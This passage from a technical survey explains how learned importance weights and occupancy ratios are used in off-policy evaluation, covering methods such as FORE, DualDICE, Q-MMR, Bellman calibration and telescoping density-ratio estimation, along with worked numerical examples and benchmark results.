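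The earlier example with equal numbers of regulars and newcomers, where B succeeds only for regulars, shows why. The weights are 0.25 and 4 for both kinds of user, so a network that keeps only what predicts the weights will discard the user's type. With the type, an accurate outcome model predicts every outcome correctly, and the doubly robust estimate has variance 0.16/*n*. Without it, the best prediction for B is 0.5, and the variance is five times as large, at 0.8/*n*. The estimate is unbiased in both cases.

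Waagepetersen and colleagues also prove that discarding information that predicts the weights but not the outcome can reduce variance. Suppose half the users are on phones and half are on desktops. The logging policy takes action B 10% of the time for phone users and 30% of the time for desktop users, while the target policy takes it 80% of the time for both. The weights on B are then 8 for phone users and 2.67 for desktop users. If B succeeds half the time on either device and action A always fails, the variance is 1.07/*n*. Ignoring the device gives B a weight of 4 for everyone and reduces the variance to 0.8/*n*. Formatting might be similar in an evaluation of a language model, if the new model formats its answers differently and raters don't care about formatting.

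An outcome-adapted method first trains a network to predict outcomes, then freezes the shared layers and learns the weights from their output. A penalty encourages the network to keep as little information as possible. In a comparison on 1,000 versions of a dataset with 737 infants, real treatment records and simulated outcomes, this method had the lowest mean absolute error, and separate networks for weights and outcomes had the highest. RieszNet, an existing shared network, performed about as well as the outcome-adapted network without the penalty when its training put little emphasis on the Riesz loss. It performed worse as that emphasis increased.

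The variance result requires the compressed context to preserve everything that predicts the average outcome and to leave the outcome's noise unchanged. If the network discards something that affects both the outcome and the logging policy's choices, such as the severity of a patient's illness, the estimate becomes biased. The standard confidence intervals remain valid only if the compression error shrinks faster than 1/√*n*. Waagepetersen and colleagues show that this is possible when the method only has to select the right variables from a list, but warn that it may not be possible for more general representations.

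## Learned weights for decisions made in sequence

In a long sequence of decisions, importance sampling multiplies one ratio per step, and its variance usually grows exponentially. Learning the weights doesn't solve this on its own, because an accurate estimate of an extreme weight is still extreme. Most methods for long sequences therefore learn a different weight, which reflects how often the target policy would lead to a given situation, regardless of the steps before it.

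### Weighting situations instead of histories

At each step, the decision maker sees a state *s*, picks an action *a* and receives an outcome *y*, and then the state changes. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later outcomes count for less, so the policy value is

$$V(\pi)=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t y_t\Big].$$

Multiplying by 1 − γ turns the discounted sum into a weighted average. The occupancy of a state–action pair, *d*<sub>π</sub>(*s*, *a*), is its share of the target policy's time, discounted in the same way. If ν(*s*, *a*) is the pair's share of the logged records, the occupancy ratio and the policy value are

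$$w(s,a)=\frac{d_\pi(s,a)}{\nu(s,a)},\qquad V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\nu\big[w(s,a)\,y\big].$$

To extend the two-action example to sequences, suppose a user who gets B is active at the next step and a user who gets A is idle, regardless of their previous state. The outcome is 1 when the user is active and 0 when the user is idle. Everyone starts idle, and γ is 0.9. The log comes from long runs of the logging policy, so users are active in 20% of the records. Under the target policy, users are active with probability 0.8 at every step after the first. Their discounted share of time spent active is therefore 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which is also the policy value.

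| State and action | Share of the log | Target occupancy | Occupancy ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle, A | 0.64 | 0.056 | 0.0875 |
| Idle, B | 0.16 | 0.224 | 1.4 |
| Active, A | 0.16 | 0.144 | 0.9 |
| Active, B | 0.04 | 0.576 | 14.4 |

The largest weight is 14.4 however long the sequence, while the product of ratios for ten Bs in a row is more than a million. The average outcome at the tenth step is 0.8. With 1,000 trajectories, the per-decision estimator of that average has a standard deviation of 11.4. Using the true occupancy ratios for that step reduces it to 0.10.

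The reduction comes from averaging. At any given step, the occupancy ratio of a state-action pair is the mean of the products of step ratios over all logged histories that lead to it. This averaging is harmless only if the process is Markov, meaning that the outcome and the next state depend only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. If offers stop working on users who have already had several, and the state doesn't record past offers, the estimate will be biased.

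An analyst can make the Markov assumption safer by putting more history into the state, but then fewer histories share a state and the ratios become more extreme. If the state is the entire history, only one route leads to each state, and the occupancy ratio is again the full product of per-step ratios. Occupancy ratios therefore offer no advantage for a language-model agent whose state is its whole transcript, unless someone finds a shorter summary that still predicts what happens next.

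Overlap also becomes harder to guarantee. Van der Laan, Hubbard and colleagues (2025) point out in *Semiparametric Double Reinforcement Learning with Applications to Long-Term Causal Inference* that a randomised experiment ensures overlap in actions but not in the future states that continued use of an intervention produces. For example, a one-month trial of a recommendation algorithm may contain no users whose habits have adapted to it over a year.

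The ratio is also harder to learn than the weight for a single decision, where the analyst can estimate the Riesz loss by drawing target actions in the logged contexts. To estimate the loss for a sequence, she would need states that the target policy reaches after several steps, and only deployment would produce those. She can't compute the loss on held-out data either, so she has no direct way to choose a penalty or decide when to stop training.

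### The balance equation

Fortunately, the occupancy ratio satisfies an equation that involves only single steps. Choose a random step from a trajectory of the target policy, giving step *t* the probability (1 − γ)γ<sup>*t*</sup>. With probability 1 − γ it is the first step. Otherwise it directly follows a step chosen in the same way. For any function *f* of state and action, therefore,

$$\mathbb{E}_{d_\pi}[f(X)]=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_0[f(X_0)]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{d_\pi}[f(X^+)].$$

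Here *X* is a state–action pair, *X*₀ is the first pair under the target policy, and *X*⁺ is the pair after *X*, with its action drawn from the target policy. Replacing the averages over the occupancy with weighted averages over the log gives the balance equation:

$$\mathbb{E}_\nu\big[w(X)\{f(X)-\gamma f(X^+)\}\big]=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_0[f(X_0)].$$

The analyst can estimate every term except *w*. Each logged record contains a state, an action and the next state, and she draws the next action from the target policy. She doesn't need the logging probabilities. With γ = 0, the equation reduces to the reweighting identity for a single decision.

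In the example, let *f* be 1 for active users and 0 for idle ones. Everyone starts idle, so the right side is 0. The left side is the weighted share of active users minus 0.9 times the weighted share who get B, since those are the users who become active next. With the true ratios, these shares are 0.72 and 0.8, so the left side is also 0.72 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.

One choice of *f* has a special role. The value function *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the expected discounted sum of outcomes from a given state and action onwards, if the target policy takes over afterwards. It equals the average immediate outcome plus γ times the average of *Q* at the next pair. Substituting it for *f* shows that, for any candidate weight *g*,

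$$\mathbb{E}_\nu[g\,y]-V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\nu\big[g(X)\{Q(X)-\gamma Q(X^+)\}\big]-(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_0[Q(X_0)].$$

The error in the value estimate equals the amount by which the weights violate balance for *Q*. Weights can be badly wrong in other ways and still give the right value. Because *Q* is unknown, most methods are designed to balance a class of functions that might contain it.

### Searching for violated balance

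Liu, Li, Tang and Zhou developed an influential version of this approach in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018). They learn a ratio for the states alone, which in the example is 0.35 for idle users and 3.6 for active ones, and multiply it by the ordinary action ratio of 0.25 or 4. This avoids multiplying action ratios over time but still requires the logging probabilities, or an estimate of them.

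Uehara, Huang and Jiang (2020) removed that requirement with minimax weight learning, which learns the ratio for state–action pairs directly. It chooses the weight function whose worst violation is smallest:

$$\min_{g}\ \max_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\ \Big|\mathbb{E}_\nu\big[g(X)\{f(X)-\gamma f(X^+)\}\big]-(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_0[f(X_0)]\Big|.$$

The function *f* is called the critic, and 𝓕 is the class of critics to search. If 𝓕 is a suitable set of kernel functions, the worst violation has an exact formula, so only the weights need fitting. If the weights and the critic are both neural networks, they have to be trained against each other, which can be unstable.

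DualDICE (Nachum, Chow, Dai and Li, 2019) starts from the Riesz loss, half of which is ½𝔼<sub>ν</sub>[*g*²] − 𝔼<sub>*d*π</sub>[*g*]. The second term requires samples from the target occupancy. DualDICE avoids them by writing the weight as *g*(*X*) = *f*(*X*) − γ𝔼[*f*(*X*⁺) | *X*]. By the equation for a randomly chosen step, the second term then equals (1 − γ)𝔼₀[*f*(*X*₀)], which requires only samples of first steps.

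The first term now contains the square of an average over next states. The log usually has one next state per record, and squaring a single draw would add that draw's variance to the loss. DualDICE therefore uses the fact that ½*u*² is the maximum of *gu* − ½*g*² over *g*, which leads to

$$\min_f\max_g\ \mathbb{E}_\nu\big[g(X)\{f(X)-\gamma f(X^+)\}-\tfrac12 g(X)^2\big]-(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_0[f(X_0)].$$

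Apart from the ½*g*² term, this is the same balance violation as in minimax weight learning. The inner function *g* is the estimated ratio and *f* is the critic.

### How wrong weights pass a weak critic

If the only critic is a constant function, the weights are balanced whenever they average 1. Giving every record a weight of 1 meets this condition, and the estimate is then 0.2, the average outcome in the log.

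A richer critic can still miss the error. Suppose 𝓕 contains every function of the state but no function of the action. The weights 1.025 for idle users and 0.9 for active users then satisfy every balance equation, but give an estimate of 0.18 when the true value is 0.72. These weights are the occupancy ratios of the logging policy, starting from an idle user. The target policy enters the balance equation only through the actions in *X*₀ and *X*⁺, so a critic that ignores actions can't distinguish the two policies.

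The value function does depend on the action. In this example, it is 6.48, plus 1 if the user is active, plus 0.9 if the action is B. Adding an indicator for B to the critics is therefore enough to detect the error. The violation for *Q* is 0.18 − 0.72 = −0.54, which equals the error in the estimate.

With three critics (a constant, an indicator for active users and an indicator for B), weights pass if they average 1 and give active users a share of 0.72 and B a share of 0.8. The lowest-variance weights that do this are −0.4, 3.35, 2.85 and 6.6, in the order of the table. None is close to its true ratio, but the estimate is exactly 0.72. It is also probably less noisy than with the true ratios, because the weights' mean square is 4.9 instead of 8.7. But if success required an active user to get B, the same weights would give an estimate of 0.26 instead of the correct 0.58.

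Learning the ratio itself requires a much richer critic class than learning one value. In *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness*, van der Laan and Kallus (2026) say the usual condition is that the critic class must contain the difference between every candidate weight and its one-step update under the balance equation. The analyst chooses the weight and critic classes before seeing any of these differences, and the logged data do not confirm that the critic class is rich enough.

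### Fitted occupancy-ratio evaluation

Van der Laan and Kallus remove the critic by applying the one-step update repeatedly. Their method, fitted occupancy-ratio evaluation (FORE), works as follows.

1. Give every logged record a weight of 1.
2. Build a sample of target rows, with a share of 1 − γ from first steps and a share of γ from the pairs *X*⁺ that follow the logged records, using the current weights.
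3. Fit the density ratio between these rows and the log, and use it as the new weights.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the weights settle.

Step 3 is an ordinary density-ratio problem with the Kullback–Leibler loss from the single-decision case. The analyst can solve it with boosted trees or a neural network. If the ratio is e<sup>*h*</sup>, rescaled to average 1, the loss is

$$\log\mathbb{E}_\nu\big[e^{h(X)}\big]-(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_0[h(X_0)]-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_\nu\big[g_{\text{old}}(X)\,h(X^+)\big].$$

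With exact updates, the value estimate in the example goes from 0.2 to 0.18 to 0.72 and stays there. The first update changes how often the weighted log contains B, and the second adjusts the share of active users to reflect that change. Most processes need more updates because past states and actions affect them for longer.

The procedure converges because each exact update multiplies the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the current weighted log to the target occupancy by at most γ. The update passes both distributions through the same transition, which can't make them easier to tell apart, and then mixes each with the same distribution of first steps. Fitting a restricted model with the Kullback–Leibler loss preserves this contraction if the model can represent the true ratio, even if it can't represent the intermediate weights. If the model can only approximate the ratio, the weights approach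 it to within an error that depends on how good the best approximation is.

This requirement is still substantial. In the example, a model that takes only the state as input can't represent the true ratios, and FORE with such a model converges to the same wrong estimate of 0.18. The theory also assumes that the ratio is positive throughout the logged data and that the model's log-ratios are bounded. The sampling term in the bound on the value error is proportional to 1/(1 − γ), so raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes it about ten times as large.

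### Correcting the scale of an estimated ratio

An estimated ratio may put the records in roughly the right order while getting the sizes wrong. Van der Laan and Kallus (2026), in *Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, extend the isotonic calibration of single-decision weights to this case. They run FORE again, but allow only weights that keep the order of the estimated ratios. Each update groups the records as in the single-decision method and gives every group the weight

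$$\frac{\text{the group's share of the target rows}}{\text{the group's share of the log}}.$$

The procedure needs a rule for when to stop, but no critic or penalty. With unlimited data, it reaches the exact ratios from any initial estimate that ranks the four pairs in the example correctly.

Calibrated weights satisfy the balance equation for every function of the weights themselves. This is weaker than being right. The misleading weights of 1.025 and 0.9 are already perfectly calibrated, because any function of them is a function of the state. Van der Laan and Kallus prove that the mean absolute error of the weights is at most

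$$\frac{\text{calibration error}+\text{refinement error}}{1-\gamma},$$

where the refinement error is the smallest root mean squared error that any transformation of the weights could achieve. Calibration reduces only the first term. The second is large here because the weights give A and B the same value.

### Recursive Riesz losses for short sequences

Many medical and economic applications have only a few decisions, and effects may differ from one to the next. An analyst can then fit a separate weight function for each step. Chernozhukov, Newey and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic debiased machine learning for dynamic treatment effects and general nested functionals*, developed the general theory with recursive Riesz representers, which build each step's weights from those of the step before. For a policy value, the loss at step *t* is

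$$R_t(g)=\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[g(h_t,a_t)^2\big]-2\,\mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\hat g_{t-1}\sum_a\pi(a\mid h_t)\,g(h_t,a)\Big],$$

where *h*<sub>*t*</sub> is the history before the decision and *ĝ*₀ = 1. The first step uses the ordinary Riesz loss. At later steps, the previous weights make the logged histories resemble those of the target policy, and the new weights correct for the next action.

If *g* can use the whole history, the minimizer is the previous weight times the new action ratio, so the recursion reproduces the product from importance sampling. If the process is Markov and *g* uses only the current state and action, the minimizer is the occupancy ratio for that step. In the example, the largest weight is 4 at the first step and 16 at the second. At the third step, it is 64 if *g* uses the whole history and 16 if *g* uses only the current state and action.

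Fitting the weights directly also avoids multiplying several estimated ratios. *A Riesz Representer Perspective on Targeted Learning* (2026) describes both multiplying separately estimated step weights and estimating the cumulative weight directly, and recommends the direct estimate for stability. Chernozhukov and colleagues report that their method was less biased and more precise in simulations than some earlier methods, which multiply inverse probabilities.

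Errors can still build up across steps. Suppose the analyst uses indicators for the current action as features and applies the earlier ridge penalty of 0.1 at every step. The weights then average 0.71 after one step and 0.03 after ten. Self-normalising at each step would correct only part of this error, as with a single decision.

*Generated outcomes as generated regressors* (2026) shows that, with linear features, minimizing the recursive loss amounts to balancing the features one step at a time. At each step, the new weights make the feature averages over the logged state-action pairs match the averages that the previous weights give when target actions replace the logged ones in the same states. Viviano and Bradic's dynamic covariate balancing is similar, but for a fixed sequence of treatments. It also requires non-negative weights, limits the largest one, and gives weight only to people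 who have followed the sequence so far.

### One weight for each record

Li and Jiang (2026), in *Q-MMR*, also work forwards through the steps but don't fit a weight function. Their method gives each of the *n* trajectories its own number at each step, chosen to minimise

$$\max_{f\in\mathcal{F}_t}\Big|\frac1n\sum_i w_t^{(i)}f(s_t^{(i)},a_t^{(i)})-\frac1n\sum_i w_{t-1}^{(i)}f(s_t^{(i)},\pi)\Big|,$$

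where *f*(*s*, π) is the average of *f* over the target policy's actions. If several sets of weights do equally well, the method takes the one with the smallest mean square.

With as many free weights as records, the weights could overfit the outcomes. Li and Jiang avoid this by choosing the weights at each step before using that step's outcome or anything later. In their proof, each outcome is written as the value function at that step minus the value function at the next step, plus noise that averages zero. When the matching is exact, the value functions of successive steps cancel, leaving the policy value and the weighted noise. The class 𝓕 has to contain the true value function at each step, but the weights don't have to resemble the occupancy ratio.

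The resulting error bound, which holds with probability 1 − δ, is the sum of the matching errors plus

$$V_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2(T+1)/\delta)}{n}}\ \sum_{t=0}^{T}\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i\big(w_t^{(i)}\big)^2},$$

where *T* is the number of steps and *V*<sub>max</sub> is the largest possible total outcome. The size of 𝓕 doesn't appear, and the analyst can calculate the whole bound from the log. It can be very loose, however. With ten steps, a maximum total of 10, 10,000 trajectories and weights with a root mean square of 2, the bound at 95% confidence is ±7.3. With a million trajectories it is ±0.73.

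For linear functions, Q-MMR gives exactly the same estimate as fitted Q-evaluation, the standard way to estimate a policy value without weights. Fitted Q-evaluation repeatedly predicts the outcome plus γ times its own previous prediction for the next pair. Even when the class contains the true value function, these predictions can grow at every repetition, and the corresponding Q-MMR weights can grow exponentially with the number of steps. A stronger condition, Bellman completeness, prevents this by requiring that updating any function in the class gives another function in the class.

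Q-MMR's guarantee also requires independent trajectories, so it doesn't cover logs from a policy that was updated during data collection. Because the method minimises the weights one step at a time, small weights at one step can force larger ones later.

### Ratios and fitted value functions compared

Van der Laan and Kallus tested FORE on two problems where fitted Q-evaluation is unstable. The first is a variant of a 1995 counterexample by Baird with seven states, one of which makes up 5% of the log and 79% of the target occupancy. The true value function is a multiple of a single known feature, so the regression estimates only one coefficient. Under the logged distribution, each iteration of fitted Q-evaluation multiplies the error in that coefficient by 2.1, so the error grows about 1,700-fold in ten iterations. FORE converges to the true ratio. Weighting the regression by that ratio lowers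 the multiplier to 0.80, so the value estimate also converges.

The second problem has a continuous state and action and normally distributed noise. The table shows root mean squared errors of the value estimate with 10,000 logged transitions, over 300 repetitions. Minimax Q-learning fits a value function using a critic.

| Method | What it learns | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted Q-evaluation, linear | Value function | 41,800 |
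| Minimax Q-learning | Value function | 0.025 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation weighted by FORE | Both | 0.052 |
| Minimax weight learning | Occupancy ratio | 0.319 |
| FORE | Occupancy ratio | 0.428 |
| DualDICE | Occupancy ratio | 0.543 |

FORE had the most accurate ratios of the three ratio methods at every sample size, but minimax weight learning had the most accurate value estimates. In the simulations with single decisions, too, the best weights did not give the best estimate. The design made the task easier for all three methods, because their models included the true log-ratio as a feature. It also made the task easier for the value-function methods, whose class contained the true value function, but one of them still failed completely.

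An analyst who has both functions can combine them in a doubly robust estimator:

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_0[\hat Q(X_0)]+\mathbb{E}_\nu\big[\hat g(X)\{y+\gamma\hat Q(X^+)-\hat Q(X)\}\big].$$

As with a single decision, the estimator's bias is the average product of the error in the ratio and the amount by which *Q̂* violates its one-step equation.

### Results on benchmark tasks

Voloshin, Le, Jiang and Yue (2019) compared importance sampling, fitted value functions, doubly robust combinations and the state ratios of Liu, Li, Tang and Zhou on tasks ranging from small graphs to a video game. No method was best on every task, and the ranking depended on factors such as the length of the sequence and how much the evaluated policy differed from the one that collected the data. Fu, Norouzi and colleagues (2021) published a benchmark for deep-learning methods on simulated control tasks. Its metrics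 are the absolute error of the estimates, how well they rank a set of policies, and how much worse the policy with the highest estimate is than the best policy in the set.

Van der Laan and Kallus provide more recent evidence on learned ratios in their calibration experiments. They used logs of three simulated robots from D4RL, a 2020 collection by Fu and colleagues. These experiments covered 12 pairs of dataset and target policy, with γ = 0.99 and either 10,000 or 50,000 transitions. They also used a version of CartPole, the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, with γ = 0.995. The table gives the mean absolute error of the estimated policy value before and after isotonic Bellman calibration. NeuralDICE is a later relative of DualDICE.

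| Estimator | D4RL, before | D4RL, after | CartPole, before | CartPole, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FORE, neural network | 0.465 | 1.03 | 0.123 | 0.133 |
| DualDICE | 1.90 | 0.495 | 0.212 | 0.124 |
| Minimax weight learning | 0.685 | 0.579 | 0.183 | 0.127 |
| NeuralDICE | 8.91 | 0.741 | 0.186 | 0.0568 |

Before calibration, FORE had the lowest error on both benchmarks, even though its violations of the balance equation on D4RL were by far the largest of the four methods. Calibration made FORE's value estimates worse, although it reduced those violations from 63.9 to 0.24. It helped the other three methods, and NeuralDICE went from last place on D4RL to within a factor of two of the best result.

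Averaged over the methods, calibration lowered the D4RL error from 2.99 to 0.71. Much of this drop came from one pair, the HalfCheetah robot with an expert policy, whose error fell from 20.1 to 0.18. Without that pair, the average fell from 1.43 to 0.76. The error fell for 11 of the 12 pairs, but some errors remained large, such as 3.07 for the HalfCheetah pair labelled medium-high.

The benefit of calibration also depended on how evenly the original weights were spread. Calibration reduced the mean error by 81% when the effective sample size was at least half the size of the log, and by 75% when it was between a tenth and a half. It increased the error by 17% when the effective sample size was below a tenth. Van der Laan and Kallus suggest a correction with fewer free parameters, such as a log-linear one, for logs with limited coverage or few records.

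## When the target policy leaves the region the logs cover

A log with a very small effective sample size contains little of the target policy's behavior. Some logs contain none of it, which is a separate problem and needs a different remedy.

### Thin overlap and missing overlap

When overlap is thin, the true weight is very large but finite, so a large enough log will eventually give the right answer. If the logging policy never takes an action that the target policy takes, overlap is missing and no amount of data helps, because the logs would look the same whether that action always succeeded or always failed.

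Suppose the target policy in the two-action example takes A 20% of the time, B 50% of the time, and a new action C 30% of the time. The logs still contain only A and B, so the weights are 0.25 and 2.5. The weighted estimate is 0.2 × 2.5 × 1 = 0.5, which treats every C as a failure. The weights average 0.7 instead of 1, so an analyst who checks the average will notice that something is missing. Self-normalising hides this by making the weights average 1. It also raises the estimate to 0.71, because it assumes that C does as well as the average of A and B, weighted by how often the target policy takes them. The logs are consistent with any value from 0.5 to 0.8.

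Chen and colleagues describe confusing actions that are rare in the logs with actions that are absent from them as a common mistake. Capping the weights makes an estimate more stable, but it can't supply the outcome of an action that nobody took. The opposite mistake, treating rare actions as absent, discards usable data.

A trajectory has no importance weight if even one of its steps is missing from the logs. If the target policy has a 1% chance at each step of doing something the logs never contain, 63% of its 100-step trajectories include at least one such step. Language models usually give every token some probability, so overlap between two models is more often thin than missing. But many systems sample only from the most likely tokens, which gives all other tokens a probability of zero.

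### A target policy that moves away from the logs

Thin overlap gets worse very quickly as the two policies separate. Suppose the action is a dose, measured on a scale where logged doses follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The target policy's doses have the same variance but are centred at *d*. The weight on a dose *a* is

$$w(a)=\exp\!\big(da-\tfrac12 d^2\big),\qquad \mathbb{E}_\mu[w^2]=\exp(d^2).$$

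The outcome is 1 if the dose exceeds 2, perhaps because it causes a side effect, and 0 otherwise. The analyst has 1,000 logged doses and compares known weights with the simplest learned ones, which use a constant and the dose as features. Minimising the Riesz loss gives

$$\hat g(a)=1+da,$$

whose mean square is only 1 + *d*². The table assumes that she fitted these weights to a very large separate sample, so the only noise comes from the 1,000 items.

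| Target centre | Mean squared true weight | Effective share of the log | True value | Known weights: standard deviation | Learned weights: average estimate | Learned weights: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 37% | 0.159 | 0.037 | 0.077 | 0.016 |
| 2 | 54.6 | 1.8% | 0.500 | 0.230 | 0.131 | 0.027 |
| 3 | 8,103 | 0.012% | 0.841 | 2.85 | 0.185 | 0.039 |

Estimates made with the known weights are right on average at every distance, but at a distance of 3 any single estimate is too unreliable to use. Half the target policy's doses are above 3, and 26% of logs contain no dose that high. Most logs give an estimate that is too low. About 3% contain a dose above 4, and a single such dose adds at least 1.8 to an estimate that should be 0.84. An analyst who splits her log in two, or looks at her largest weights, will probably see that she can't trust the estimate.

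There is no such warning with the learned weights. At a distance of 3, the estimate is close to 0.185 in every log, and an ordinary 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.11 to 0.26. The learned weights have a mean square of 10, so the nominal effective sample size is 100, whereas the true weights would give about 0.12.

The answer is stable because it relies on the assumption that outcomes rise in a straight line with the dose. Using these weights is equivalent to fitting the best straight line to the logged outcomes, 0.023 + 0.054*a*, and reading off its height at a dose of 3. If the assumption holds, this works very well. For an outcome equal to the dose, the learned weights give the right answer of 3 with a standard deviation of 0.14, while the known weights have a standard deviation of 17. But the logs contain too few high doses to show whether the line continues.

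Making the model more flexible doesn't steadily improve the estimate. Adding the squared dose as a feature raises the average estimate at a distance of 3 from 0.185 to 0.67 and makes it almost four times as noisy. Adding the cubed dose raises the average to 1.40, an impossible value.

Some learned weights fail visibly. The true weights here are the exponential of a linear function of dose, and minimizing the Kullback–Leibler loss would fit that function by making the weighted average of the logged doses equal the target average of 3. That's impossible with positive weights when the largest logged dose is below 3, as it is in 26% of the logs. The loss then has no minimum, and the coefficients grow until the software stops.

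### Why the loss misses the error

The Riesz loss penalises large weights only at logged items. A log of 1,000 doses usually has none above about 3.2, but when the target policy is at a distance of 3, 42% of its doses lie above that point. Only the form of the model, the penalty or early stopping limits the weights there. Analysts generally choose these settings to keep weights moderate, so the result looks reasonable.

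When the target policy is far from the logged doses, the log contains few of the doses that contribute most to the mean squared weight. If the target is centred at *d*, multiplying the squared weight by the density of logged doses gives a bell curve centred at 2*d*. With the target at 3, half of the mean squared weight comes from doses above 6, and the logging policy gives about one such dose in a billion. With the target at 2, half comes from doses above 4, about one logged dose in 32,000, and with the target at 1, half comes from doses above 2, about one in 44.

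Validation doesn't solve this for the simple model. At a distance of 3, its loss is about −10 on both the training data and new data, so there is no sign of overfitting. The true weights have a loss of −8,103, but the analyst doesn't know that number and can't estimate it reliably from 1,000 items.

Neural networks can make the same error. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) reports that the estimated ratio can be far below the true one where the denominator is close to zero, even with one-dimensional normal distributions. It attributes part of the problem to ReLU networks, a common type that extrapolates linearly outside its data. In the dose example, by contrast, the true weight grows exponentially.

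### The density chasm

Learning weights with a classifier leads to another form of the same problem. When two distributions are far apart, a classifier can be almost perfectly accurate and still give a poor estimate of their ratio. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020) named this the density-chasm problem in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*.

Learned weights can be far off here because the classification loss hardly changes once the classifier is confident. If the true odds that a row came from the target policy are a million to one, the cross-entropy loss on a target row is about 0.000001. If the classifier gives odds of a billion to one, the loss falls by less than 0.000001, but the weight is a thousand times too large. In the dose example with the target at 7, two samples of 1,000 usually don't overlap at all. When they don't, making the classifier steeper always lowers its sample loss,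 whatever the true ratio is.

Rhodes and colleagues found that the problem typically appears when the Kullback–Leibler divergence from target to logging distribution exceeds about 20 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). In the dose example the divergence is *d*²/2, so a distance of 3 gives 4.5 nats. Divergences add up over independent dimensions, so five independent doses, each at a distance of 3, would give 22.5 nats. For a language model, an average divergence of 0.2 nats per token adds up to 20 nats over a 100-token response. At that divergence, by Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule, importance sampling would need roughly exp(20), or 485 million, logged responses even with perfectly known weights.

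Learned weights can fail even when the divergence is below 20 nats. Rhodes and colleagues' simplest demonstration used two normal distributions centred at zero, one with a standard deviation of 1 and the other of one millionth. The divergence between them is only about 13 nats. The model had the correct form and a single unknown parameter, so neither a bad model nor poor optimisation could explain a failure. With 10,000 samples, the fitted parameter was still far from correct, and each equal reduction in error required multiplying the sample size. Hines and Miles use the term "density chasm" more broadly, for any region that has many target observations and few or no logged ones.

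### Telescoping through intermediate distributions

Rhodes and colleagues' solution is to replace one hard comparison with several easy ones. They create a chain of intermediate distributions *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*<sub>*m*−1</sub> between the target *p*₀ and the logging distribution *p*<sub>*m*</sub>, train a classifier on each neighbouring pair, and multiply the resulting ratios:

$$\frac{p_0(x)}{p_m(x)}=\frac{p_0(x)}{p_1(x)}\cdot\frac{p_1(x)}{p_2(x)}\cdots\frac{p_{m-1}(x)}{p_m(x)}.$$

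For a target dose of 3, the intermediate distributions could be centred at 1 and 2. Neighbouring distributions are then 1 apart, so each ratio has a mean square of 2.7 instead of 8,103. The analyst can sample from the intermediate distributions without having formulas for them. Each sample is a weighted sum of a random target item and a random logged item, with coefficients chosen to preserve the variance. For discrete data, she can combine some components of one item with the rest of another.

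In the one-parameter problem, telescoping was more accurate with 100 samples than the single classifier with 100,000. In a second test with normal distributions, the single classifier became severely inaccurate when the divergence exceeded 20 nats, while telescoping remained accurate up to 80 nats with 320 variables. Telescoping also worked on grids of handwritten characters, where the components were discrete and the divergence was about 35 nats. Rhodes and colleagues consider language a promising application, though they didn't test it. Good intermediate distributions for text could be hard to find, because a response that joins half of one text to half of another may be unlike anything either model writes.

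Errors multiply along the chain. If each ratio is 10% too high for an item, three of them make the weight 33% too high, and 20 make it almost seven times its correct value. Another source of error is that the classifier for the distributions centred at 3 and 2 is trained mostly on doses between 0 and 5, but the weighted estimate uses it on logged doses, half of which are below 0.

Srivastava, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy*, showed that this mismatch can make the final estimate badly wrong. They estimated the ratio between two narrow normal distributions centred at −1 and 1, using three intermediate distributions. Each of the four classifiers estimated its ratio accurately on samples from the distribution in its own denominator. On samples from the two original distributions, the individual ratios and their product were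 clearly wrong. Rhodes and colleagues had noticed the possible mismatch but did not find it a problem in their experiments. They suggested that sharing most of the network among the classifiers helped each one generalise.

Srivastava and colleagues instead train one classifier on all the distributions at once to identify which one an item came from, so it never has to estimate a ratio for a kind of item missing from its training data. The log-ratio of any two distributions is the difference between the classifier's scores for them. The intermediate distributions need to overlap with both of the distributions being compared. In the example above, a single heavy-tailed intermediate distribution was enough to give a much better estimate.

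More recent methods replace the chain with a continuous path. *One-Step Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2026) describes how they write the logarithm of the ratio as an integral along the path:

$$\log\frac{p_1(x)}{p_0(x)}=\int_0^1\frac{\partial}{\partial t}\log p_t(x)\,dt,$$

where *p*₀ is now the logging distribution and *p*₁ the target. If the centre of the dose distribution moves steadily from 0 to 3, the integrand is 3(*a* − 3*t*), and the integral is 3*a* − 4.5, the correct log-weight. The paper's own method approximates the integral in a single step to save computation. But the problem of using a ratio far from its training data remains: *Estimating Implicit Expected Log Density Ratios* (2026) notes that with intermediate distributions, the items of interest may be unlike the training data of some or even all of the component ratios.

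Telescoping also doesn't add data to a short log. Even if it recovered the dose weights perfectly, the analyst would only have the known weights from the table, with a standard deviation of 2.85 at a distance of 3. The resulting estimate would be right on average but less stable than the wrong one it replaced.

### Relative density ratios

Another approach is to learn a ratio that can't become extreme. *Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison* (2011) puts some of the target distribution in the denominator:

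$$r_\alpha(x,a)=\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\alpha\,\pi(a\mid x)+(1-\alpha)\,\mu(a\mid x)}=\frac{w}{\alpha w+1-\alpha}.$$

This equals the ordinary weight when α = 0. For any larger α, it never exceeds 1/α, even for actions the logging policy never takes. *Change-Point Detection in Time-Series Data by Relative Density-Ratio Estimation* (2012) explains that this helps because the convergence rate of Kanamori and colleagues' approximate least-squares method depends on the largest value of the true ratio. In the dose example, the ordinary ratio has no largest value at any distance above 0.

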